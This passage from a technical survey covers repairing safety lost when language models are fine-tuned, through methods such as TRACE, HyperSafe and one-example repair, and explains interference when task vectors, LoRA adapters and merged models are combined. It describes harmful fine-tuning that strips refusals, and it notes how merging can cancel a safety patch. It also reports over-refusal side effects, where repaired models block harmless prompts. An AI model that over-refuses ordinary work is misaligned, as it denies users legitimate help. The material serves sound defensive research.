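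The repair reduced the attack success rate to zero on every damaged version of Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B became slightly safer than before fine-tuning, though Mistral still answered 15–23% of the harmful requests. Task scores fell by at most 0.3 points. The repair also worked on GPT-4.1, although OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples.

To explain why so little data is enough, Zhang, He and colleagues examined the gradient that the example produces. In each model they tested, the 20 strongest singular directions accounted for 86–95% of the sum of the gradient's squared singular values. Changing the weights along those 20 directions alone restored safety, so the correction could be stored as a low-rank patch. This finding is partly automatic, because a matrix's gradient for one example is a sum of rank-one terms, one for each token, and a short example therefore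 can't have a gradient of high rank. A comparison with the average gradient over the full set of refusals gives better evidence. The main directions of the two gradients had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap, which suggests that different refusals push the weights in similar directions.

Aliev and colleagues got worse results from the same method. Across twelve fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, it lowered the average harmful rate on one test from 22.4% to 0.7%, but it also lowered average task accuracy from 69.3% to 54.0%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice science exam dropped from 86.6% to 18.8%, which is below chance and so again suggests refusals or a failure to pick an option. Zhang, He and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they used more safety examples, which added little safety and lowered task scores. Even one example repeated ten times may be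 too much safety data for some models.

### TRACE and the problem of varying damage

A provider that fine-tunes models for many customers can't know how much safety each model will lose, because customers choose their own data and number of epochs. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that increasing RESTA's strength, γ, raised the share of safe answers from a maliciously fine-tuned model from 10.5% to 74.4%, but cut the summarization score of a harmlessly fine-tuned model from 50.4% to 6.3%. In RESTA's terms, the two models have different values of λ, and no single γ suits both.

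Their solution is to train a patch on many levels of damage in advance. TRACE starts with the aligned model and a new LoRA adapter, φ, and alternates between two steps:

1. Detach the adapter and train the model's own weights on a batch of harmful answers and ordinary tasks, which makes the model slightly less safe.
2. Freeze those weights, attach the adapter, and train only the adapter on a batch of refusals and ordinary tasks.

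In symbols, with step sizes η_θ and η_φ,

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η_θ∇L(θₜ₋₁; harmful answers and tasks)

φₜ = φₜ₋₁ − η_φ∇L(θₜ + φₜ₋₁; refusals and tasks)

The model becomes steadily more damaged, and the adapter, φ, has to keep correcting it. At the end, the provider discards the damaged model and keeps only φ. The provider then repairs a customer's model by adding φ at full strength, without testing to choose a coefficient. Unlike an adapter trained on one model's failures, φ has to work on models that did not exist when it was made.

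Li and colleagues trained a rank-64 adapter on 5,000 harmful questions from the public BeaverTails dataset and 5,000 ordinary instructions. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B after full fine-tuning on three harmful datasets. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to StrongReject, a separate set of harmful requests.

| Model and harmful training data | No repair | RESTA | Safe LoRA | One example | TRACE |
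|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 100 examples | 18 | 99 | 18 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama, 500 examples | 10 | 15 | 8 | 67 | 100 |
| Llama, 1,000 examples | 11 | 8 | 23 | 13 | 100 |
| Qwen, 100 examples | 3 | 10 | 4 | 36 | 100 |
| Qwen, 500 examples | 5 | 3 | 53 | 53 | 100 |
| Qwen, 1,000 examples | 2 | 3 | 38 | 2 | 100 |

The paper's reported gain of up to 77 percentage points comes from the third row, where TRACE reached 100% and the best alternative, Safe LoRA, reached 23%. On the smallest dataset, RESTA and one-example repair already made Llama almost completely safe. The results for one-example repair conflict with those of Zhang, He and colleagues, who reported full recovery even after training on 1,000 harmful examples. The two teams used different harmful data and tests, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

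TRACE also kept the safety rate at or above 98.7% as Li and colleagues increased fine-tuning from 5 to 30 epochs. On models fine-tuned on six mixtures of harmful examples and an ordinary task, the rate was at least 94%. A projection method called SafeDelta was slightly safer on two of the mixtures, but it sometimes made the model much worse at the ordinary task, cutting one Llama model's math accuracy from 40% to 2%.

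Alternating between the two steps seems to be essential. Doing so raised the safety rate from 9.6% to 100%. An adapter trained only on the undamaged model raised it to 16.0%, and one trained only on the most damaged version did not raise it (9.0%). Leaving ordinary tasks out of either step produced a patch that made the model repeat the same tokens endlessly.

TRACE changed task scores by at most 1.7 points. The largest loss was in math, on a Qwen model trained on a mixture of math problems and harmful examples. These changes are measured against the fine-tuned model, so they exclude any skill already lost in fine-tuning. A Qwen model trained on math problems scored 42% with or without TRACE, but 66% with Safe LoRA. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can damage existing math skills and that some other methods partly restore them. Adding the patch to the original Llama model, without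 customer fine-tuning, lowered its MMLU score by 0.3 points overall and by 1.1 points in science and math.

Over-refusal is a larger concern. Every refusal in the training data is the same sentence, and the ordinary tasks are clearly harmless, so the adapter never has to learn the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Li and colleagues tested only clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, leaving borderline cases to future work. They also report safety rates only for models trained on at least some harmful data, so their results don't show whether accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning is easier to repair, though it may be.

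Replacing RESTA's safety vector with the TRACE adapter helps show where the improvement comes from. At its strongest setting, RESTA's own vector reached 74.4% safety and a summarization score of 6.3%. Adding the TRACE adapter in the same way raised these to 97.8% and 46.3%. Adding a patch to the weights can therefore work well even on badly damaged models if the patch is good enough.

### HyperSafe and repair without changing the weights

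HyperSafe attaches a small side network to the fine-tuned model without changing the model's weights. The side network uses the model's activations on a prompt to calculate a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds 0.5, the system refuses. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual. The side network has 3–4% as many weights as the model.

Training a new side network for every fine-tuned model would be slow, so Aliev and colleagues trained a hypernetwork, a network that generates the side networks. They first fine-tuned a base model on 18 datasets and trained a separate side network for each version, using harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The hypernetwork learned to predict a side network's weights from the model's "fingerprint", the average activation in each layer over 50 prompts from the model's own task. For a new fine-tuned model, the operator collects the fingerprint and runs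 the hypernetwork once to generate the side network.

HyperSafe was tested on twelve datasets that the hypernetwork had not seen, using Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Fine-tuning had raised average harmful rates to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the test. HyperSafe lowered the rate to below 1% for every fine-tuned model. Side networks generated for LoRA models also worked on fully fine-tuned versions of the same models, lowering the average harmful rate from 14.6% to 0.1%.

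Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% on Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% on Qwen. Since the fine-tuned model answers every prompt that passes the filter, these losses must come from harmless prompts that the filter blocked. On Llama, accuracy at classifying news fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, so the filter must have blocked at least 3.5% of those harmless articles. Fingerprints made from ten prompts caused more blocking, and using more than 50 prompts brought no further improvement.

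All of these tests use plain harmful requests, and a filter that checks the prompt might do worse on jailbreaks that disguise the request. HyperSafe is easy to remove because detaching the side network restores the fine-tuned model exactly, but it is closer to a custom-made filter than to a weight patch.

### What each method requires

The methods differ as much in what the developer must have as in how well they work:

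| Method | Other models needed | Safety data | Work for each fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Aligned model and an unaligned copy | 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, once | One addition, but the best γ varies |
| Safe LoRA | Aligned model and its pretrained version | None | Projection, with a threshold to choose |
| SafeMERGE | A safety-aligned model | None beyond what trained that model | Selecting and merging layers |
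| CSULoRA | Aligned model and its pretrained version | None | One calculation, no tuning |
| One-example repair | None | One question with a refusal | Ten epochs of training |
| TRACE | Aligned model | 5,000 harmful questions with both harmful answers and refusals, once | One addition, no tuning |
| HyperSafe | 18 fine-tuned versions of the same model, once | Harmful prompts to train the hypernetwork, once | 50 task prompts and one run of the hypernetwork |

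A company that has only its own fine-tuned model can use one-example repair, but it should check carefully for lost skills. It can't use Safe LoRA or CSULoRA if the model's maker has not released the pretrained version, because both methods need V, the difference between the aligned and pretrained weights. They also assume that this difference comes mainly from alignment training.

TRACE and HyperSafe make most sense for a provider with many customers. In a timing comparison by Li and colleagues, preparing TRACE for Llama-3.1-8B took about 21 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for RESTA. Applying the patch then took 0.4 seconds per model with TRACE and 6.7 seconds with RESTA. TRACE therefore saves computing time only if the provider has more than about 175 customers, so its main practical advantage is that the provider doesn't have to choose a new γ for each one.

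## Why patches interfere when they are combined

The owner of a deployed model will eventually want to fix two flaws at once, but two patches that each work alone can fail together. When Arif and colleagues averaged a toxicity prefix with a gender-bias prefix, the toxic rate returned to 100%. Task vectors and adapters can also disrupt each other. They combine by addition, so simple algebra explains much of the interference.

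### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, defined what it would mean for patches not to interfere. Suppose each task vector τₜ has its own set of inputs Dₜ, such as the photos of traffic signs that it helps a model to read, and no input belongs to two sets. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on an input x. The ideal is then

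f(x; θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ_base + λₜτₜ) if x is in Dₜ

f(x; θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ_base) if x is in none of the sets

A model with several patches is weight disentangled if it responds to each patch's inputs as it would with only that patch applied, and to all other inputs as the base model would. Even useless patches can meet this definition, because it concerns whether patches are independent, not how well they work.

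For two patches, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the departure from this ideal with a disentanglement error. It is the share of inputs in D₁ on which adding the second patch changes the model's prediction, plus the share in D₂ on which adding the first patch does. If these shares are 5% and 3%, the error is 0.08. The owner of a language model could compute something similar by counting the prompts on which a second patch turns a refusal into an answer, or vice versa. The error doesn't cover inputs outside both sets, so it doesn't replace control tasks.

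In CLIP image models, the error was small near the base weights and grew once both scaling coefficients exceeded 1. Patches are therefore more likely to interfere when a developer applies them with large coefficients. In larger models, the error stayed small over a wider range of coefficients.

This tolerance seems to come from pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also trained image models on the same eight tasks starting from random weights. The smaller model, ViT-B/32, averaged 48.5% accuracy when trained on each task separately, but adding the eight task vectors together gave only 5.5%, about the same as the untrained model's 5.3%.

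Safety patches often break the definition's assumption that no input belongs to two sets. A patch that improves instruction following applies to every instruction, including the harmful ones that a refusal patch is meant to catch. On a harmful instruction, the model with both patches would have to match the output it gives with each patch alone, which is possible only if those two outputs agree.

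### The first results with addition

Ilharco and his co-authors established the usual baseline in 2022 with eight image tasks. They divided the combined model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on that task alone. This ratio averaged 98.9% when they added two task vectors and 91.2% for the best model with all eight.

These figures depend heavily on the model. On the same eight tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues kept 76.5% with the smallest CLIP model they tested and 88.8% with the largest. Ilharco and colleagues found that the learning rate matters too, since raising it reduced the accuracy of combined models faster than that of the individual models. They suspect this explains some of their uneven results with language models that other people had fine-tuned.

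One language experiment tested whether adding a task vector from another model can improve a model on a single task. For each of four text-classification tasks, researchers tried vectors from 427 public versions of the T5 language model and kept the one that worked best on held-out data. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6, a small gain for the best of so many candidates.

To explain why addition worked, Ilharco and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each pair of image task vectors. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are orthogonal (perpendicular). Most of the cosines were close to 0. The largest were among three digit-reading tasks and between two satellite-image tasks. Ilharco and colleagues speculated that near-orthogonality lets task vectors combine with little interference.

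### Why orthogonal patches can still interfere

Orthogonality is a single fact about two lists of weights, while interference depends on what the patched model does with each input. Even in one layer, the two can come apart. Suppose one patch adds a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and another adds a matrix with rows (0, −1) and (0, 0). Multiplying the matrices entry by entry and summing gives zero, so the patches are exactly orthogonal. Their effects on three inputs are:

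| Input | Added by first patch | Added by second patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The patches cancel completely on the last input. If the first input number indicates harmful content, the second indicates a clear instruction, and the first output number pushes the model toward refusal, then they cancel on a harmful request phrased as a clear instruction.

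Patches can also interfere when they change different layers of a network. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input x by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, so its output is *ab*x. Both weights start at 1. One patch adds 1 to *a* and the other adds 1 to *b*. As lists of weight changes, the patches are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. Either patch alone raises the output from x to 2x, so if their effects simply added, both together would give 3x. Instead, the output is 2 × 2 × x, or 4x. The extra x comes from the product of the two changes, so it appears only when both patches are applied.

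In a real network, the same effect for small changes is approximately

λ₁λ₂ τ₁ᵀHτ₂

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. It describes how the effect of changing one weight depends on the value of another. Orthogonality makes τ₁ᵀτ₂ zero, but τ₁ᵀHτ₂ can still be large. The formula also helps explain why strong patches collide more often, since doubling both coefficients quadruples this term.

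Low cosine similarities are at best a weak sign of compatibility, because they would also be expected by chance. The same problem applies to the orthogonality claim of Mou and colleagues.

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that a single property of the model, abbreviated TFS, is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes weight vectors orthogonal. On this account, orthogonality is a by-product of the condition that prevents interference, but it may still be a useful target because developers can't enforce TFS directly. The paper's method, OrthoReg, promotes orthogonality instead, and the paper reports that this consistently improved several task arithmetic methods.

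### Linearized fine-tuning

One way to eliminate the product of two changes is to replace the network with a version that has no such products. Linearization keeps only the first-order effect of each weight change:

f_lin(x; θ_base + τ) = f(x; θ_base) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ_base)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, calculated once at the base model. Because τ appears only in the last term, the effect of two patches is exactly the sum of their separate effects. In the *ab*x example, the linearized output with both patches is 3x.

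Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly, as some researchers had suspected. They applied ordinary task vectors to linearized CLIP models. The nonlinear part clearly mattered, because adding all eight vectors to the linearized ViT-B/32 gave an average accuracy of 57.1%, compared with 71.4% when they were added to the original network.

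They then fine-tuned the linearized models directly, so that training could find the best weight changes for that form of the model. The table compares the resulting vectors with ordinary ones. Higher accuracy is better for addition, while lower accuracy on the target task is better for subtraction.

| Edit | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary vectors added | 71.4% | 75.5% | 85.1% |
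| Eight linearized vectors added | 76.5% | 81.3% | 88.5% |
| One ordinary vector subtracted | 24.0% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| One linearized vector subtracted | 10.9% | 11.3% | 7.9% |

The linearized vectors outperformed ordinary vectors in every comparison, and subtracting either kind left the models with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. When vectors were added, the advantage of linearization was smallest for the largest model, at 3.4 points. Larger models may need linearization less because each weight changes less during fine-tuning, which keeps the network closer to its linear approximation.

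Linearization doesn't stop patches from affecting each other's inputs. The layer in the one-layer example is already linear, and its patches still cancel. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found the same limit in practice. Linearized ViT-B/32 models that started from random weights reached 27.8% accuracy on separate tasks, but only 3.8% after addition.

The method also has drawbacks. Linearized models usually do slightly worse on a single task than ordinary fine-tuned ones. Training takes about twice the memory, and running the model takes two to three times as long, because the computer has to calculate derivatives along with the output. Adding the vector to the ordinary network would avoid the extra time but lose the guarantee that effects add up, which applies only to the linearized network.

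Better disentanglement doesn't always produce a better model. On an image classifier pretrained without CLIP's text labels, linearization raised the share of single-task accuracy retained after adding the task vectors from 52.2% to 66.1%. But the combined model's accuracy fell from 54.9% to 41.8%, because the linearized models had learned the separate tasks much less well. The main experiments all used image models. For language, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues checked only that a T5 model had low disentanglement error near its base weights on one pair of tasks, judging film reviews and answering questions.

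### When addition and subtraction provably work

In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how interference depends on the relationship between tasks. They call two tasks aligned if learning one helps with the other, contradictory if it harms the other, and irrelevant if neither affects the other.

The proof uses simple classification tasks. Each task has a pattern μ, which is a unit vector. An input is a collection of tokens, some equal to μ, some equal to −μ, and the rest meaningless for that task. The correct label is positive if μ appears more often than −μ. The relationship between two tasks is measured by the dot product α = μ₁ᵀμ₂, which is positive for aligned tasks, zero for irrelevant ones and negative for contradictory ones.

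The model receives the first task vector at full strength and the second at strength λ:

θ_new = θ_base + τ₁ + λτ₂

A simplified version of the argument shows where the conditions come from. Suppose each vector gives a response of 1 to its own pattern and α to the other pattern. The combined response is 1 + λα on the first task and λ + α on the second. For both to be at least 1, λ must be at least 1 − α, and λα can't be negative. This leads to three cases:

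- Irrelevant tasks (α = 0) need a λ of about 1, so the developer adds both vectors at full strength.
- Aligned tasks need less of the second vector. If α = 0.8, a λ of about 0.2 is enough.
- Contradictory tasks have no suitable λ. If α = −0.8, the second task needs a λ of at least 1.8, which changes the response on the first task from 1 to −0.44. Adding both vectors at full strength leaves each task with a response of only 0.2.

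Li, Zhang and colleagues prove these conditions up to small error terms. For subtraction, the order of difficulty reverses. A developer can subtract a contradictory or irrelevant task vector without harming the first task, as long as λ isn't too large. If the tasks are aligned, the developer can remove one and keep the other only when the alignment is weak.

The same researchers tested these predictions with an image model that classified colored digits as odd or even. In the first task, 95% of the odd digits were red and 95% of the even digits were green, so the model could use color as a shortcut. The second task used random colors (irrelevant), nearly the same color pattern (aligned) or the opposite pattern (contradictory). They estimated α from the similarity between the two fine-tuned models' outputs, then tried values of λ from −1 to 2. The table shows accuracy at the best λ for each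 purpose.

| Relationship | Estimated α | Keep both: task 1 | Keep both: task 2 | Remove task 2: task 1 | Remove task 2: task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.16 | 91.8% | 88.4% | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | 0.89 | 95.6% | 92.5% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | −0.85 | 79.5% | 62.5% | 94.2% | 5.0% |

In the aligned case, the best "removal" used λ = 0, so any subtraction did more harm than good. In the contradictory case, the model failed to learn both tasks well but easily lost the second. It scored 5.0%, where guessing would score 50%, because the color shortcut almost always gave the wrong answer.

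Subtracting a contradictory task's vector can even be useful. In another test, the target task resembled one available task and contradicted another. Using the similar task's vector alone gave 88.1% accuracy. Multiplying it by 1.2 and subtracting 0.6 times the contradictory task's vector gave 91.7%, close to the 92.2% from training on the target task itself.

The theory also held in Phi-1.5, a small language model with 1.3 billion weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained it to continue the text of two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book. The score for reproducing that book fell by 37%, but the score for the second Harry Potter book also fell by 35%, and the score for *Pride and Prejudice* by 15%. With a LoRA version of the vector, the scores fell by 36%, 24% and 14%, in the same order, so the smaller patch did less damage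 to the related book.

The proof covers only a transformer with one layer and one attention head, working on yes-or-no tasks. It also assumes random starting weights, although Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that larger image models can combine task vectors only after pretraining. The theorem about subtraction doesn't require the model to have learned the second task beforehand, so it is better evidence that subtraction can spare a wanted skill than that it can remove an established flaw.

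### Refusing harmful requests and following instructions

These categories are still useful for safety patches. For example, one patch might train a model to refuse harmful requests, and another might train it to always follow instructions. The patches don't conflict on a request for a recipe, since both allow the model to answer. But they call for opposite responses to a request for a poison recipe, so the tasks are contradictory on exactly the inputs that matter for safety. If the theory carries over, no scaling coefficient will satisfy both, and the owner must either prioritize one patch or accept a model that does both jobs unreliably.

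A better remedy is to change one of the tasks. If the developer trains the second patch to follow harmless instructions and refuse harmful ones, both patches push the model to refuse harmful requests. They may still conflict on borderline requests, such as a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix.

Subtraction has the opposite problem. Complying with harmful requests is closely related to following instructions in general, so the two skills are probably aligned and subtracting one is likely to weaken the other. This may partly explain why RESTA, which in effect subtracts harmful compliance, left two small models worse at following instructions than they were before fine-tuning. Li, Zhang and colleagues didn't test a refusal patch, but their estimate of α suggests a check that takes little compute. A developer could run both fine-tuned models on the same prompts and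 compare their outputs before combining anything.

### The error from averaging LoRA matrices separately

With LoRA adapters, a developer can also create interference by using the wrong formula. An adapter's weight change is the product BA. It may seem natural to combine two adapters by averaging their B matrices and their A matrices, which gives a new adapter of the same size. But the product of the averages is

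½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼B₁A₁ + ¼B₂A₂ + ¼B₁A₂ + ¼B₂A₁

Each patch keeps only a quarter of its strength, while a true average would keep half. The other two terms in the formula are products of factors that were not trained together.

These products can do harm because each pairs the inputs that one adapter responds to with the output of the other. Suppose the first adapter makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the second makes it explain medical matters in plain language. The product B₁A₂ then pushes the model toward refusing medical questions. Real adapters have several rows and columns with less clear meanings, but the example shows how incorrect arithmetic alone could cause over-refusal.

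The result also depends on which of many equivalent pairs of matrices training happened to produce for each adapter. For example, flipping the signs of both B and A doesn't change an adapter's behavior, but averaging each original matrix with its flipped copy gives zero for both, so the patch disappears.

The correct average uses the full products:

½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂

Averaging the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ creates no unwanted terms, but the result's rank can be as high as the sum of the original ranks. Two rank-16 adapters generally need a rank-32 adapter, which the developer can build exactly by placing ½B₁ and ½B₂ side by side and stacking A₁ on top of A₂. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that takes 262,144 numbers, the same as storing both adapters. Eight rank-16 adapters could need a rank of 128. A singular value decomposition can reduce the rank, but it discards the weakest directions,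 which may include part of a patch's effect. The higher rank doesn't matter if the developer plans to fold the patches into the base weights.

Two simple methods avoid this problem. If the adapters share the same A matrix, averaging only the B matrices gives the exact average of their updates. If both patches are needed at full strength, the model can add B₁A₁x and B₂A₂x to the layer's output without combining the matrices. Neither method prevents the other kinds of interference.

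### Task vectors from reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence on combining task vectors comes from models that learned by imitating examples. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, studied Qwen3-8B, a language model, trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model carries out errands across simulated apps and hidden tests check the result.

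McClendon trained one rank-16 LoRA adapter on AppWorld's easiest tasks and another on tasks of medium difficulty, then compared the two weight changes. Their cosine similarity was 0.06 to 0.10. About 65% of the weights that one adapter changed noticeably were also changed noticeably by the other, largely because both modify the same matrices. On those shared weights, the two changes had the same sign 51.9% of the time, about what chance would give.

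The cosine between the two specialists was small but larger than chance would produce. It rose during training, from 0.002 after one round to 0.103 after nine, so the specialists were learning a little in common. Pairs of random rank-16 adapters had cosines below 0.0001, while two checkpoints from the same training run had a cosine of about 0.8.

Their behavior had much more in common than their weights did, as the table shows. McClendon applied two algorithms for merging task vectors, TIES and RAM+, to the full weight changes, which avoids the unwanted LoRA products. Partial credit is the average share of hidden tests a model passed. The total includes hard tasks that almost no version solved.

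| Version of Qwen3-8B | Easy tasks solved | Medium tasks solved | All tasks solved | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8% | 2.1% | 6.6% | not reported |
| Easy-task specialist | 31.6% | 4.2% | 12.5% | 0.379 |
| Medium-task specialist | 29.8% | 10.4% | 13.7% | 0.523 |
| Trained on both | 36.8% | 10.4% | 16.1% | 0.539 |
| TIES merge | 35.1% | 8.3% | 14.3% | 0.446 |
| RAM+ merge | 36.8% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 0.459 |

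The medium-task specialist solved almost as many easy tasks as the easy-task specialist. By the definitions of Li, Zhang and colleagues, the tasks look aligned, at least from medium to easy, yet the weight changes are nearly orthogonal. A developer who looked only at the cosine similarity might conclude that the two patches were unrelated.

Both merged models solved about as many tasks as the model trained jointly on both sets. With only 168 test tasks, none of the differences between the trained models was statistically significant, so the result doesn't prove that merging is as good as joint training. On partial credit, which is more sensitive to small differences, both merges scored significantly below the jointly trained model and the medium-task specialist.

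Dilution is a likely explanation, because averaging weakens any change that only one patch makes, even when the patches don't conflict. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.1, their average extends only 55% of that length in the direction of each vector. In line with this, McClendon found that the merged models' scores on individual tasks were closer to the average of the two specialists' scores than to the better one. Algorithms that rely on sign agreement can't help much here, since there is so little of it.

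These measurements cover one pair of adapters, one training run for each model and about ten rounds of reinforcement learning. Two patches for unrelated flaws might have a different geometry, and so might patches made by full fine-tuning.

Other studies cited by McClendon differ on how much the cosine matters. In a 2024 experiment, Xiong and colleagues increased the cosine between task vectors while holding each model's own performance fixed, and the merged model collapsed, so a high cosine can do harm. But Marczak and colleagues reported in 2025 that the cosine only weakly predicted how well a merge would work, and that two weight changes can have a low cosine even when their strongest singular directions overlap heavily. The method Crisostomi calls Task Singular Vectors is used to find interference in those directions, one layer at a time, and is meant to reduce it before merging.

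## Merging methods and how well safety patches combine

An owner who wants several patches in one model has to turn them into a single set of weights. The simplest way is to average the patched models. If θ₁ to θₙ are *n* patched copies of the same base model, and τ₁ to τₙ are the patches, then

θ_merged = (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n = θ_base + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n

The right-hand side shows that averaging applies every patch at 1/*n* of its strength. Two patches each run at half strength and ten at a tenth, even if they don't conflict at all. The owner can also choose unequal weights that add up to one. With two models this is called interpolation:

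θ_merged = (1 − w)θ₁ + wθ₂

Task arithmetic does not require the weights to add up to one. It can apply ten patches at 0.4 each, or all ten at full strength, but a larger total weight moves the model further from the base, where interference is more likely.

Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a useless model, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose neuron 1 responds to insults and neuron 2 to dates in one network, and the other network has them the other way round. The average has two neurons that respond weakly to both. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that fine-tuning from a shared base avoids this problem, since each neuron keeps the role it had in the base. Fine-tuned copies also stay close together, and a standard bound shows why that helps:

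error(θ_avg) ≤ ½[error(θ₁) + error(θ₂)] + (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here L is an upper bound on how sharply the error can curve, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two models. Doubling the distance quadruples the last term.

The bound is only a weak guarantee that a safety patch will survive merging. If the patched model has an error of 0.2 on a set of refusals and the other model has an error of 2.0, the averaged model can have an error as high as 1.1 plus the bound's last term, so a merge can lose half of the fix and still satisfy the bound.

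### TIES-Merging

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified two ways in which averaging loses information. An entry that matters to one patch shrinks when the other patches have values near zero for the same weight, and entries with opposite signs cancel. Their method has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest entries, regardless of sign, and setting the rest to zero. The default is to keep the top 20%.
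2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining entries and taking the sign of the total.
3. Average the entries that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros and entries with the opposite sign.

The developer then multiplies the result by a scaling coefficient and adds it to the base model.

Take two patches with three entries each, and keep the two largest entries of each patch:

| Step | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
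|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.8 | −0.05 | 0.3 |
| Patch B | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Patch A, trimmed | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Patch B, trimmed | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + |
| TIES result before scaling | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Plain average | 0.15 | 0.275 | 0.2 |

TIES restores the strength that averaging loses, but it discards patch B's −0.5. If that entry was part of a safety fix, TIES moves the weight by 0.8 in the wrong direction, while plain averaging moves it by only 0.15 in that direction.

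The developer can prevent this by scaling up the safety patch before the sign election. Doubling patch B changes its first entry to −1.0 and the total for weight 1 to −0.2, so the merge keeps the negative sign. Patch A then loses its largest entry instead. The developer has to decide which patch matters more because the algorithm has no information about this.

A safety patch is especially likely to be overridden when it is merged with many task patches, because their small changes to a weight can add up to more than its one large change. If nine task patches each change a weight by +0.1 and the safety patch changes it by −0.8, the positive changes total 0.9, so TIES drops the safety patch's change and moves the weight by only +0.1, the average of the other nine.

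Yadav, Tam and colleagues found that, across eleven tasks, models trimmed to the top 20% of their changes performed about as well as models that kept all of them. Sign conflicts were common even after trimming. They occurred between as few as two models and between models trained on the same task, and became more frequent as more models were merged.

On T5-Large, a language model with fewer than a billion weights, plain averaging scored 59.6 across a set of tasks, task arithmetic 73.3 and TIES 76.9. Separately fine-tuned models averaged 88.8, about 12 points above the best merge. The ranking depended on having held-out data to tune the settings. Without it, task arithmetic beat TIES on the smaller T5-Base, 73.2 to 69.7. These 2023 tests did not include a safety task.

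### Learned coefficients and singular directions

AdaMerging, another method from 2023, keeps simple addition but learns the scaling coefficients. It can use a separate coefficient for each patch in each layer, so two patches in a 32-layer model would have 64. Gradient descent adjusts them to make the merged model's predictions on unlabeled examples as certain as possible. Certainty is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy in classification, but a model can comply with a harmful request as confidently as it can refuse one. For a safety patch, the developer would probably need to include examples of correct refusals. AdaMerging also requires gradients from the full model, so *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) leaves it out of its tests on large models.

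TIES and AdaMerging treat a weight matrix as a list of numbers. Task singular vectors, which Crisostomi covers in his thesis, preserve its structure as a matrix. The method takes the singular value decomposition of each patch in each layer and keeps only the strongest components. Every component has an input direction *v*, which determines what it responds to, and an output direction *u*, which determines what it adds. Different patches may have overlapping directions, so the method replaces them all with the closest set of perpendicular ones. It then rebuilds and adds the patches:

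W_merged = W_base + Σᵢ Uᵢ′ Sᵢ Vᵢ′ᵀ

Here Uᵢ′ and Vᵢ′ contain the adjusted directions of patch *i*, and Sᵢ contains its original strengths.

For example, suppose one patch adds output along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), about 53° apart. The closest perpendicular pair is (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), which turns each direction away from the other by about 18°. Each patch keeps 95% of its strength along its original direction, while its strength along the other patch's original direction falls from 60% to 32%.

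This adjustment may also separate patches that did not conflict. If two safety patches use the same direction to make the model refuse, the overlap is useful, but the method treats it the same as harmful interference.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, adapted the method to safety and related goals. Their version, RESM, weights each patch in each layer according to its unusually large changes, those more than three standard deviations above the average for their row. The weights of all patches add up to one. It also chooses how many components to keep with the formula

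k = d(0.2 + 0.6Ω)

where *d* is the size of the matrix and Ω is the share of its entries that changed by less than 0.1. If half of the entries in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changed by less than that, the method keeps 2,048 components. Fine-tuning normally changes weights by far less than 0.1, however, so unless the software rescales the changes first, Ω will be close to 1 and nearly every layer will keep about 80% of its components.

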